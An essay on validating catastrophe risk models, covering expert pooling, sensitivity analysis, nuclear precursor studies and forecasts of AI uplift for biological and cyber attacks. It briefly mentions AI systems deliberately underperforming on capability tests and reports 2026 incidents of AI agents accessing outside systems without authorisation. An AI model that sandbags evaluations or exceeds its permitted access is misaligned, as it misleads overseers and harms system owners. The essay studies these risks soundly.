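*An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard Curves* (Cornell, 1991) explains why the mean can be far above the median. For very rare events, experts' uncertainty often covers a factor of a hundred or more. Even if it is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it has a long upper tail on an ordinary scale, which pulls the mean up. The mean therefore also depends on how uncertain the experts are.

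Suppose two studies have the same median, 1 in 100,000 a year, but the 85th percentile is four times the median in the first study and ten times the median in the second. If the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, the mean is about 2.4 times the median in the first study and about 12 times in the second. The two means therefore differ by a factor of almost five.

The studies had used very different methods to estimate one input, how quickly shaking weakens with distance from an earthquake. Livermore asked several experts separately, while EPRI held a workshop and then selected three models. One of Livermore's experts, Expert 5, had combined Californian data on how an earthquake's intensity relates to ground motion with eastern data on how intensity falls with distance. Critics argued that the Californian relationship might not hold in the east, and that combining the two this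 way biased the results. They also questioned how well his model fitted recordings of eastern earthquakes.

The US Department of Energy, which had to set seismic criteria for its own sites, reviewed the dispute in *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves at Department of Energy Sites* (1992). It compared the studies' median curves at a ground acceleration of 0.20g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The table shows the department's median ratio of Livermore's figure to EPRI's.

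| Sites | With Expert 5 | Without Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 |

One person's model therefore accounted for most of the typical gap between the medians, even though medians are supposed to resist outliers. His influence was greatest in the upper percentiles of Livermore's results, which largely determine the mean. The Department of Energy noted that his input could dominate those percentiles, particularly at rock sites.

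The Department of Energy reports that a consultancy, Jack Benjamin and Associates, traced the difference in the means to assumptions in which the experts themselves had little confidence, so the dispute can't be blamed entirely on one expert. An assumption with a small weight can still control the mean if it implies a very high hazard. EPRI's lower figures could also be wrong, because EPRI may have underestimated the uncertainty about ground motion.

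The department's own rules called for mean estimates, but its working group rejected both studies' mean curves. The interim solution started from the two median curves, with Expert 5 left out of Livermore's, and added a correction for uncertainty. When a draft brought Expert 5 back in to calculate the correction, one reviewer objected that including him raised the resulting ground acceleration by 25 to 40%. Expert 5 later changed his model.

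### What the earthquake committee concluded

No one found a fully satisfactory explanation for the gap, so the two studies' sponsors and the Department of Energy set up the committee that wrote the SSHAC guidance, with Cornell as a member. The committee didn't try to decide which study was right. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that such studies differed mainly because of procedure, including how analysts represented disagreement. They warned that under equal weights, one indefensibly high probability can swamp the others and produce a result that nobody considers representative, not even the expert who gave that probability.

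They accept equal weights only if the experts are equally credible, their evidence is independent or overlaps to the same degree, and the panel is an unbiased sample of informed opinion. Suppose one member of a panel of five holds an unusual view, and four qualified people outside the panel would all side with the other members. Equal weights give the view one-fifth of the total, although only one of the nine people holds it.

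That correction depends on knowing what the wider community thinks, and for AI, people would first have to agree on who belongs to it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the typical specialist's estimate of extinction from AI would have looked high among the superforecasters. Budnitz and colleagues call someone an outlier only if their view is both very different from the rest of the panel's *and* poorly supported by logic or data. A validator should insist on the second condition. Critics could compare Expert 5's model with recordings of real earthquakes, but no recordings exist to compare with Expert A's probabilities. Anyone who wants to give A less weight would have to identify an error in her reasoning, not just show that she disagrees with B and C.

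### From 15% to 1.6%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, shows how much a headline estimate can depend on the choice of summary statistic. It estimates the chance that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) permanently disempowers humanity, assuming someone builds one. It uses a survey that asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%.

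The author then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer drew one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds was equivalent to a probability of about 1.6%, which the essay presents as the community's best guess. The essay puts the simple average at "perhaps around 15%".

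The essay says the results are skewed because high draws can't make up for low ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the result. This is correct and explains why most of the products are small. The essay also checks that the method itself doesn't create the skew. When its author varied each of Carlsmith's own probabilities by no more than 1%, the simulation returned almost exactly Carlsmith's original result.

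But a skewed distribution doesn't make a catastrophe less likely overall. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 50% and one where it is 0.1%. The chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, about 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, and anyone who sold bets on catastrophe at that price would lose money on average. The same applies to the essay's results. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance, which is more than 1.6%.

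The geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to pool opinions, as the example of the two experts who saw new evidence showed, so the essay's use of it could be defended if the survey answers are treated as opinions rather than possible worlds. But the obvious approach would then be to pool each respondent's own total. The simulation instead pools thousands of mixtures, nearly all of which combine answers from several people. The essay concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the answers to different steps are correlated, as A's are in the toy model. When asked directly for the total, respondents gave an average answer of 23.2%, so it is odd to describe 1.6% as what this community believes.

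The geometric mean also required a decision about extreme answers, because odds are zero at a probability of 0% and undefined at 100%. The essay's author changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% but left answers of 99.9% unchanged, so they counted as more certain than answers of 100%. The author expects these changes to have little effect on the simulated results, which is plausible for this survey. In a catastrophe model, where experts may give probabilities far below 1%, raising every zero to 1% could easily determine the result.

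The essay's practical advice is better supported than its headline claim. If the risk might be either very low or very high, it is very useful to find out which, and a single average doesn't show that. However, the spread of the simulated products reflects who answered the survey and how the simulation mixed their answers, not how likely each kind of world is. The fact that half of the products fall below 3% therefore isn't enough to show that we probably live in a world with a risk that low.

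### When to report the answers separately

Pooling works best when experts broadly agree and differ only over details, and it works badly when they split into camps. On the fourth task in SaferAI's pilot, three people ended at 55% to 60% and two at 33%. The average was 48%, an estimate none of them held, and adding one more participant from either group would have changed it.

The median can be even more sensitive to who is on the panel. If three specialists say 3% and two superforecasters say 0.38%, the median is 3%. If another superforecaster who says 0.38% replaces one of the specialists, the median falls to 0.38%, although nobody has changed their estimate. In such cases the developer should report each group's estimate, its size, and why the groups disagree.

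Someone deciding whether to release an AI system may still need a single number. If the decision depends on expected harm, the arithmetic mean of the experts' complete totals is the natural choice, provided the decision-maker really would give each expert equal credence. This follows from the definition of expected value. The decision-maker should know that this doesn't make the number reliable, since in the toy model it is almost entirely A's opinion.

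The developer should choose the pooling rule before anyone sees the answers, and write down the reasons. Otherwise it could try all five rules in the toy model and publish the most convenient result. The written plan should also specify whether the analyst will average steps or totals, how to treat answers of zero, and when the organisers may exclude an expert. Budnitz and colleagues similarly recommend that the organisers and the panel discuss in advance the formal criteria for dropping members.

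A validator should then ask for every expert's total and for the pooled result under several rules. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a system if the expected rate of successful attacks is more than one every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. In the toy model, the pooled result would exceed that limit and prevent release under both rules that use arithmetic means, but not under the median or either geometric mean. The developer would have to defend its pooling rule as carefully as any of the experts' probabilities.

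## Which judgments drive the result, and how wrong would they have to be?

A developer's verdict can depend on one person's guess about one step, even when the pooling rule is fixed in advance. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs or assumptions change. It doesn't require observed outcomes, so a validator can run it on a catastrophe model today.

Suppose the developer has promised not to release the system if the estimate is above 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. The developer averages the three experts' totals in the toy model and gets 0.070, which is seven times the limit, so it can't release the system. The validator wants to know which judgments led to that result and how wrong they would have to be to reverse it.

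### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from one set of answers, here B's, and replaces each answer in turn with the lowest and highest on the panel.

| Input changed | B's answer | Lowest and highest answers | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.005 to 0.025 |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0.002 to 0.04 |
| Step 3 | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.02 |

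Varying step 2 changes the result the most. But the highest figure in the table is 0.04, a fifth of A's total of 0.2, because the method never raises two inputs together and A gives the highest probability for all three.

In a model that multiplies its inputs, doubling any input doubles the result, so the steps differ in importance only because some are more uncertain than others. Jackson and colleagues suggest that an error in an input may matter less if even a large change in that input hardly moves the result. No single step in the toy model is like this, but once the analyst averages the totals, even a large change in C's whole set of answers hardly moves the result.

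### Leaving out one expert

The average rises to 0.105 without C and to 0.100 without B, but it falls to 0.005, half the limit, without A. The verdict therefore depends on A. This test doesn't show which of her beliefs matters most, and it isn't a reason to drop her. A validator who had each expert's answers could repeat it on SaferAI's ransomware panel by running the simulation nine more times.

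### Dividing up the gap

To find which beliefs separate A from C, an analyst can use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The analyst switches the inputs one at a time from C's answers to A's, in every possible order, and credits each input with its average effect on the result.

The order of the switches makes a large difference on an ordinary scale. Switching step 1 first raises C's total from 0.0001 to 0.0005 successes a year, while switching it last raises the total from 0.04 to 0.2. Both changes multiply the total by five, so they are the same size on a logarithmic scale. Each step's share of the gap between A and C is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the overall ratio. For step 1, that is ln 5 / ln 2,000, or 21%.

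| Experts compared | Ratio of totals | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2,000 | 21% | 39% | 39% |
| A and B | 20 | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| B and C | 100 | 15% | 35% | 50% |

Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether such a ranking stays the same when the answers come from different experts. It changes in the toy model, where step 3 matters least to the gap between A and B but most to the gap between B and C. The gap between A and B is the important one for this verdict because C's total is too small to affect the average, so a validator with time to investigate only one step should start with step 2.

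SaferAI used the same logarithmic shares to divide the change between its baseline and its estimates with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives these shares for four main factors: number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack. From them, SaferAI found that no single factor drove the increases. A factor that mattered a lot in one scenario could matter little in another, or even reduce the risk. With the AI of October 2025, for example, the chance of success did not improve in the scenario about data theft and extortion, but the number of attacks rose more than in most other scenarios. Attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The simulated experts attributed this to the risk of attracting the police and to attackers' lack of infrastructure.

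SaferAI also divided the change in the chance of success among the attack steps. Its summary lists three steps where AI helps most: getting into the network, running malicious code, and doing the final damage. The results section adds two more, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. A validator should ask which list SaferAI considers correct. SaferAI entered a zero for every step a scenario didn't include, so a step can score low across the scenarios because it was often missing rather than because AI helps little with it.

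These shares don't show how large the overall change is. If AI raises one factor by 1% and doesn't change the others, that factor's share is 100%, even though the increase hardly matters. The shares also compare average estimates, so they don't show how unsure the experts were. On the ransomware panel, the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. SaferAI points out that this may simply be because a probability can't exceed 1, but Murray and colleagues still expect quantities to be the better place to start improving the estimates.

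### How far the distribution shifts

Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, proposed a measure called delta that takes the whole distribution of the result into account. The analyst simulates the result with every input uncertain, then fixes one input at a particular value, simulates again, and measures the area between the two curves. Delta is half that area, averaged over all the values the input might take:

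δ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the curve for the result y, and f(y | x) is the curve once the input is known to equal x. Delta is 0 if the result doesn't depend on the input, and 1 for all the inputs taken jointly.

Older measures calculate how much the variance of the result would shrink, on average, if the analyst learned the input's true value. Borgonovo objects that variance fully describes a decision-maker's uncertainty only in special cases, such as when the result follows a bell curve. When he compared the two kinds of measure on test models, the least important inputs were the same under both, but the ranking of the most important ones differed. Delta also keeps its meaning when inputs are correlated, whereas the usual way of dividing the variance among inputs then depends on the order in which the analyst considers them.

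Correlated inputs can still make delta hard to interpret. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) applies it to whether a result exceeds a limit. Delta is then the average change in the probability of exceeding the limit once the analyst knows the input. Here it is for the toy model and the limit of 0.01, with two ways of drawing the answers:

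| How the computer draws answers | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random expert | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| All three steps from one random expert | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In the second row, any single answer reveals which expert the computer drew, and therefore the total. Step 1 scores as high as the other steps only because its answer identifies expert A.

SaferAI's simulation also draws from one expert at a time. SaferAI calculated delta for its four main factors, found that no single one was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. That doesn't follow, because one factor could shift the distribution much more than the others and still leave a lot unexplained. Where the deltas are similar, drawing from one expert at a time may be part of the reason, as in the toy model. A validator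 could check this by calculating delta separately within each expert's draws. In eight of the nine scenarios, the "experts" are one language model in five roles, so the deltas describe that model's stated uncertainty.

### Changing the structure

All these methods keep the same three steps. Suppose a second modeller points out that attackers could skip the steps by bribing an insider, and all three experts agree that this would work in 1% of attempts. A's total rises to 0.30 successes a year, B's to 0.11 and C's to 0.10. A's total is now three times C's, down from 2,000 times. The average without A is now 0.105, ten times the limit, so the verdict no longer depends on A.

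Comparing differently built models is therefore the strongest of the tests, but it also takes the most work. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models of the same risk. If the results diverge, the modellers learn which structural assumptions matter most. If two models give different estimates of the annual damage but the same ranking of possible safeguards, a developer can still use the ranking.

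Jackson and colleagues also mention Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use to weight models by their past accuracy. Catastrophe models have no record of predictions to score, so someone would have to choose the weights by judgment. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence if the same experts supplied the numbers for both.

SaferAI ran a small version of this test by changing the benchmark behind an estimate. Murray and colleagues report that when they gave their simulated experts real AI systems' results on either Cybench or BountyBench, the uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, or 5.7% in relative terms. That difference is small for one factor, but if ten factors multiplied together each differed by 5.7% in the same direction, the result would change by about 75%.

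### How wrong would A have to be?

In break-even analysis, the validator starts from the limit and works out how large an error would reverse the verdict, instead of choosing a range and calculating the result. For the average to fall to 0.01, the three totals must add up to no more than 0.03. B and C together contribute 0.0101, so A's total could be at most 0.0199, about a tenth of her 0.2.

| Error | Size needed to reverse the verdict |
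|---|---|
| A's total is too high | 10 times |
| Each of A's three steps is too high | 2.2 times |
| The number of attempts, which all three share, is too high | 7 times |
| B's and C's totals are too high | No error is large enough |

The validator now only has to decide whether A could be wrong by a factor of ten, which is easier than deciding whether she is right. The second row shows why an error that large can't easily be ruled out. If A had said 0.23, 0.19 and 0.046 instead of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average would have been at about the limit. B's total is a twentieth of A's, so the panel already disagrees by more than a factor of ten.

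Replacing A's answer for step 1 with C's lowers the average to 0.017, still above the limit, but doing the same for step 2 or step 3 lowers it to 0.007, below the limit. New evidence about either of those two steps could therefore reverse the verdict by itself, so they are the best candidates for measurement.

The opposite verdict would be more fragile. If the developer dismissed A and released the system because B's and C's estimates average 0.005, doubling B's total would overturn the approval. That would happen if the probability of each of B's steps were 26% higher. A developer that wants to set aside the most worried expert should have to show this calculation.

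### Which question did A answer?

The break-even figures assume that the product of A's three answers is her opinion of the whole attack. That is exactly true if she answered each question on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, however closely the steps are related. But she may have given each step's chance among all attempts, whatever happened at the other steps. The rules of probability then guarantee only that

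max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P(all three succeed) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

For A's answers, that is anything from 0 to 0.1. It is 0.1 if every attempt that could pass step 3 could also pass the other two, and 0 if no attempt could pass all three. Her total could then be anywhere from 0 to 1 success a year, instead of exactly 0.2.

The true probability of passing every step will usually be higher than the product of the average success rates, because some attackers are better at everything. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and passes each step 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 18%, and multiplying that rate across three steps gives 0.6%. The real chance of passing all three is 7.4%, almost thirteen times as high. Half of the groups that pass step 1 are skilled, so the correct conditional probabilities for the three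 steps are 18%, 50% and 82%.

SaferAI's documents don't make it entirely clear which question its experts answered. SaferAI says the experts assumed success at the previous step, but Murray and colleagues' sample question about malware mentions no earlier step, though it may be a shortened illustration. A validator should read the actual worksheet, then ask each expert how many of 100 groups that start the attack could pass this step, and how many of 100 groups that have passed the earlier steps could. An expert who gives the same number twice either thinks that skill at the earlier steps doesn't carry over to this one or hasn't noticed the difference between the questions.

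If the questions are worded correctly, multiplying an expert's answers is exact, but her errors can still be related. An expert who overrates a company's defences will probably give probabilities that are too low for several steps. Suppose her 95% quantile for each of three small probabilities is three times her median, and her uncertainty about each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The mean of the product is then about twice the product of the medians if her errors are independent, and 7.4 times if they are perfectly correlated.

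Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI argues that tying every factor to a benchmark score captures some of these links. This works for links that come from the AI's ability, but not for a mistake about defenders that affects several factors at once. One tool that Touzet and colleagues list is the copula, a function that makes several uncertain quantities rise and fall together without changing their individual distributions. SaferAI left copulas out for simplicity. Ten factors would have 45 pairwise links to estimate, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra estimates may add more uncertainty than they remove. A simpler check is to run the model once with independent errors and once with perfectly linked ones, and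 see whether the conclusion is the same.

### Narrow ranges, missing routes and heavy tails

Sensitivity analysis can test only the uncertainty that somebody put into the model. All three experts in the toy model assume ten attempts a year, so the number of attempts explains none of the difference between their totals. If the true number were 100, all three totals would be ten times as high.

Ranges that are too narrow also lower the estimate. In the example with independent errors, the mean was about twice the product of the medians. If the 95% quantile for each step should be nine times the median instead of three, the mean is roughly fourteen times that product, even though the medians are the same. Since most experts in the classical model's studies scored badly on calibration, a validator should widen every range and run the model again.

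Some errors affect every input at once. SaferAI's models treat the AI system's test scores as accurate, but testers may fail to draw out everything the system can do, or the system may deliberately perform below its ability. Either would make the estimates too low in all the risk models. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other parameter if modellers included it. In the toy model, a fairly small error would be enough to cross the limit. If the system's real ability made each step 1.5 times as likely, B's and C's average would rise from 0.005 to 0.017.

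Low estimates are especially vulnerable to error from routes that nobody listed. C's answers give each attempt a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, which can be right only if all the omitted routes combined succeed less often than that. B's and C's average would reach the limit if omitted routes succeeded in only about 1 attempt in 2,000. SaferAI set the allowance for such routes to zero, and its sensitivity results could not show the effect.

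A model can also omit whole scenarios. SaferAI favoured attacks that were common in the past, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss new combinations, such as an AI agent using an AI-written worm against self-driving cars. They think these are a small part of the risk over twelve months. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models give something like a lower bound on total risk. If so, a total above the limit is a good reason to withhold a system, but a total below it doesn't show that release is safe. The total could still exceed the true risk, however, if the estimates for the included scenarios are too high.

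Heavy tails complicate the harm term in the same way. Experts G and H gave the same three quantiles for the damage from an attack, so they would look identical in an analysis based on those quantiles. Yet if no attack can cost more than \$1 trillion, attacks costing over \$1 billion account for about 60% of G's expected damage and 3% of H's. G's average damage also keeps growing as the modeller raises this ceiling, so the choice of ceiling becomes one of the most influential judgments in the model. SaferAI's damage curves all have such a ceiling. SaferAI suggests that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount. Estimating that probability would at least require the experts to give an opinion about the tail.

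## Which parts of a risk model can be tested before a catastrophe?

Once a validator knows which step could reverse a verdict, they can try to measure that step. Jackson and colleagues use the term "partial validation" for checking single components of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. A component might be an input, such as how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory, or an event that must happen before a catastrophe can. Nuclear regulators have done this for decades and encountered most of the problems that AI risk modellers now face.

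### Near misses at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* estimated how often the core of a US power reactor would melt. The figure usually quoted from it is one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). After complaints in Congress that the study sounded too certain, the Commission asked seven experts, led by the physicist Hal Lewis, to review it.

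In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the analysts had not been able to quantify common-cause failures, in which one fault, such as bad maintenance, disables several safety systems at once. The analysts also made choices that exaggerated the risk, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. In an interview on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

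In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, attributes the accident to a small loss of coolant caused by mechanical failures and human factors. The 1975 study had named small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's priorities didn't reflect this. The accident supported the study's ranking of scenarios but was much weaker evidence about how often accidents happen.

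Lewis's group had also urged the Commission to make more use of operating records. That led to Minarick and Kukielka (1982), *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, which searched plant operators' reports from 1969 to 1979 for events that could have ended in severe core damage if more had gone wrong. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which prepared the report, counts 52 significant events. In simplified form, the analyst gives each event a probability p that it would have gone on to severe core damage, and calculates

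frequency = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / (total reactor-years)

| Source | Event | Chance per reactor-year | One event every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 study | Core melt | 0.00005 | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Precursors, 1969 to 1979 | Severe core damage | 0.0017 to 0.0045 | 220 to 590 reactor-years |

The precursor range, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) summarised it, is 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure, which made the report controversial, according to a later NRC account. Industry reviewers had been arguing that the 1975 study overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the 1975 mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, widened the 1975 study's uncertainty about the probability of early deaths from a factor of 5 to a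 factor of 20. Even multiplying the core-melt figure by 20 would give only one in 1,000, which is below the precursor range.

However, the two frequencies are not quite comparable. A core can suffer severe damage without melting completely, and the 1975 study analysed two reactors, while the precursor figure is an industry average. A few events also dominate the precursor figure. Suppose the plants had run for 400 reactor-years. Three Mile Island counts as 1 because the damage happened. If two other serious events count as 0.2 each and the remaining 49 as 0.002 each, the sum is about 1.5, two-thirds of it from Three Mile Island, and the frequency is about 0.0037. The probabilities for the other events still depend on someone's analysis of what might have happened next, so the precursor method reduces judgment without removing it.

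The plants also changed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the follow-up for 1980 and 1981, found signs that the average frequency was lower. In a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group, called the frequencies in the 1975 study "more or less right". That could be true if Three Mile Island was bad luck, but at one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years was only 2%.

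A validator should also consider who did the checking. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) wrote the *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, the precursor report. They worked for Science Applications, which also employed Minarick and Kukielka and had earlier defended the 1975 numbers. Their review may have been excellent, but it was less independent than its title suggests. The precursor programme continued after the dispute, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) described one of its purposes as "a partial check" on the accident scenarios that risk models predict.

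### A capability that arrived early

Models of biological risk also have an intermediate step that can be checked. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various capabilities.

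| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI systems and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

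This was a clear test of the experts' timing, and they failed it. But it didn't test their claim that the capability would make an epidemic five times as likely. Observing epidemics can't test that claim either, because a constant annual risk of 1.5% would look implausible at the usual 5% level only after about 200 years without an epidemic. The table also gives a reason to question the claim. The median expert gave a slightly lower risk if half of all non-experts could make a virus than if there were a high score on a written test, although the first sounds more dangerous. These are medians, so no single expert need have held both views, but a validator should ask what the experts thought the test score would mean in practice.

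Once the condition has come true, the 0.3% is out of date, but the 1.5% may be too, so a developer could be wrong to treat it as the current risk. An expert who gave both figures must have thought the capability had less than a 20% chance of arriving in time, or her unconditional figure would have been higher. When she imagined AI matching virologists years ahead of schedule, she may have pictured a world in which AI was also far better at everything else. If AI passes the test and those other abilities don't arrive, she can consistently give a figure lower than 1.5%.

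Forecasters do not seem to have raised their estimate to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute, begun after August 2025, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median probability for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had matched virologists months before. The panel was different and the definition somewhat broader, so this is only weak evidence that forecasters never firmly believed the 1.5%.

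### Beginners in a laboratory

Evidence that an AI system answers virology questions well leaves open whether it can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

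The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is wide enough that AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

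After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the tasks, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

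The same statistical model gave a direct estimate of 1.32 for AI's effect on completing all three core tasks. A modeller who instead applied the 1.42 to each of three laboratory steps would wrongly conclude that AI makes success 2.9 times as likely.

The trial tested forecasters too, because Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the result.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
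|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst, which is clearly true for the success rates. But a risk model that already has a baseline needs the uplift, and the virologists' medians imply the smallest overestimate of it. I wouldn't make much of this difference, since there were only 17 virologists and the trial's interval includes all three forecast ratios. Still, it shows that a validator should decide which quantity matters before ranking the experts.

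### Moving an expert's uplift figure

Suppose an expert says that AI triples the chance of success at a laboratory step, with a 95% range from no effect to a factor of nine. The trial's pooled estimate is about 1.4. One way to combine them is to average their logarithms, weighting each by its precision:

ln u = (ln u₁ / v₁ + ln u₂ / v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two estimates of uplift, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of their logarithms, so the estimate with the narrower range gets more weight.

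| | Uplift | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 3.0 | 1 to 9 |
| Trial alone | 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Combined, if both measure the same thing | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| Combined, if the trial could be off by a factor of four for the expert's case | 2.3 | 0.9 to 5.6 |

In the third row, the trial lowers the expert's figure by 43%, which would lower the overall risk estimate by the same proportion in a model that multiplies its steps. In the fourth row, the estimate changes much less because the modeller doubts that the trial applies to the case in question. The modeller must again judge how far to trust the trial outside its own setting, but a validator can now see that judgment as a single number and challenge it.

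One reason for a large allowance is that the AI systems in the trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones could help more. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. People are also getting better at using AI, whereas these participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. These differences suggest greater uplift today, so a modeller should probably raise the trial's central estimate as well as widen its range. Other differences could raise or lower uplift. For example, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

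After learning the result, the panel expected little change if the trial were repeated. Its median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had just overestimated AI's help in the laboratory, but they had also badly underestimated its progress on the virology test, so only a repeat would show whether the new forecasts are too high or too low.

### From the laboratory to an outbreak

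A trial can't measure how much a given uplift raises the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues took the results back to their panel, and 65 people responded. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The panel also considered hypothetical trial results. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the panel's median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half succeeded with AI, a tenfold uplift, it would be 1.3%. These answers are surprisingly consistent. Suppose a share s of the risk rises in proportion to beginners' success and the rest doesn't change. The first answer implies 1 + 4s = 0.7/0.3, so s is about 33%, and the second implies 1 + 9s = 1.3/0.3, so s is about 37%. The forecasters answered roughly as if a third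 of the risk came from beginners and the rest from things like laboratory accidents and skilled attackers.

That third is worth challenging because a modeller who assumed that the whole risk rises with uplift would get a fivefold increase, whereas the panel expected a little over a doubling. No laboratory trial will confirm the figure. A validator could compare it with the record of past attempts, but that record is very short for deliberate biological attacks.

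### AI agents that went where they shouldn't

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. No catastrophe followed, so these incidents look like the AI equivalent of the 52 events at nuclear plants.

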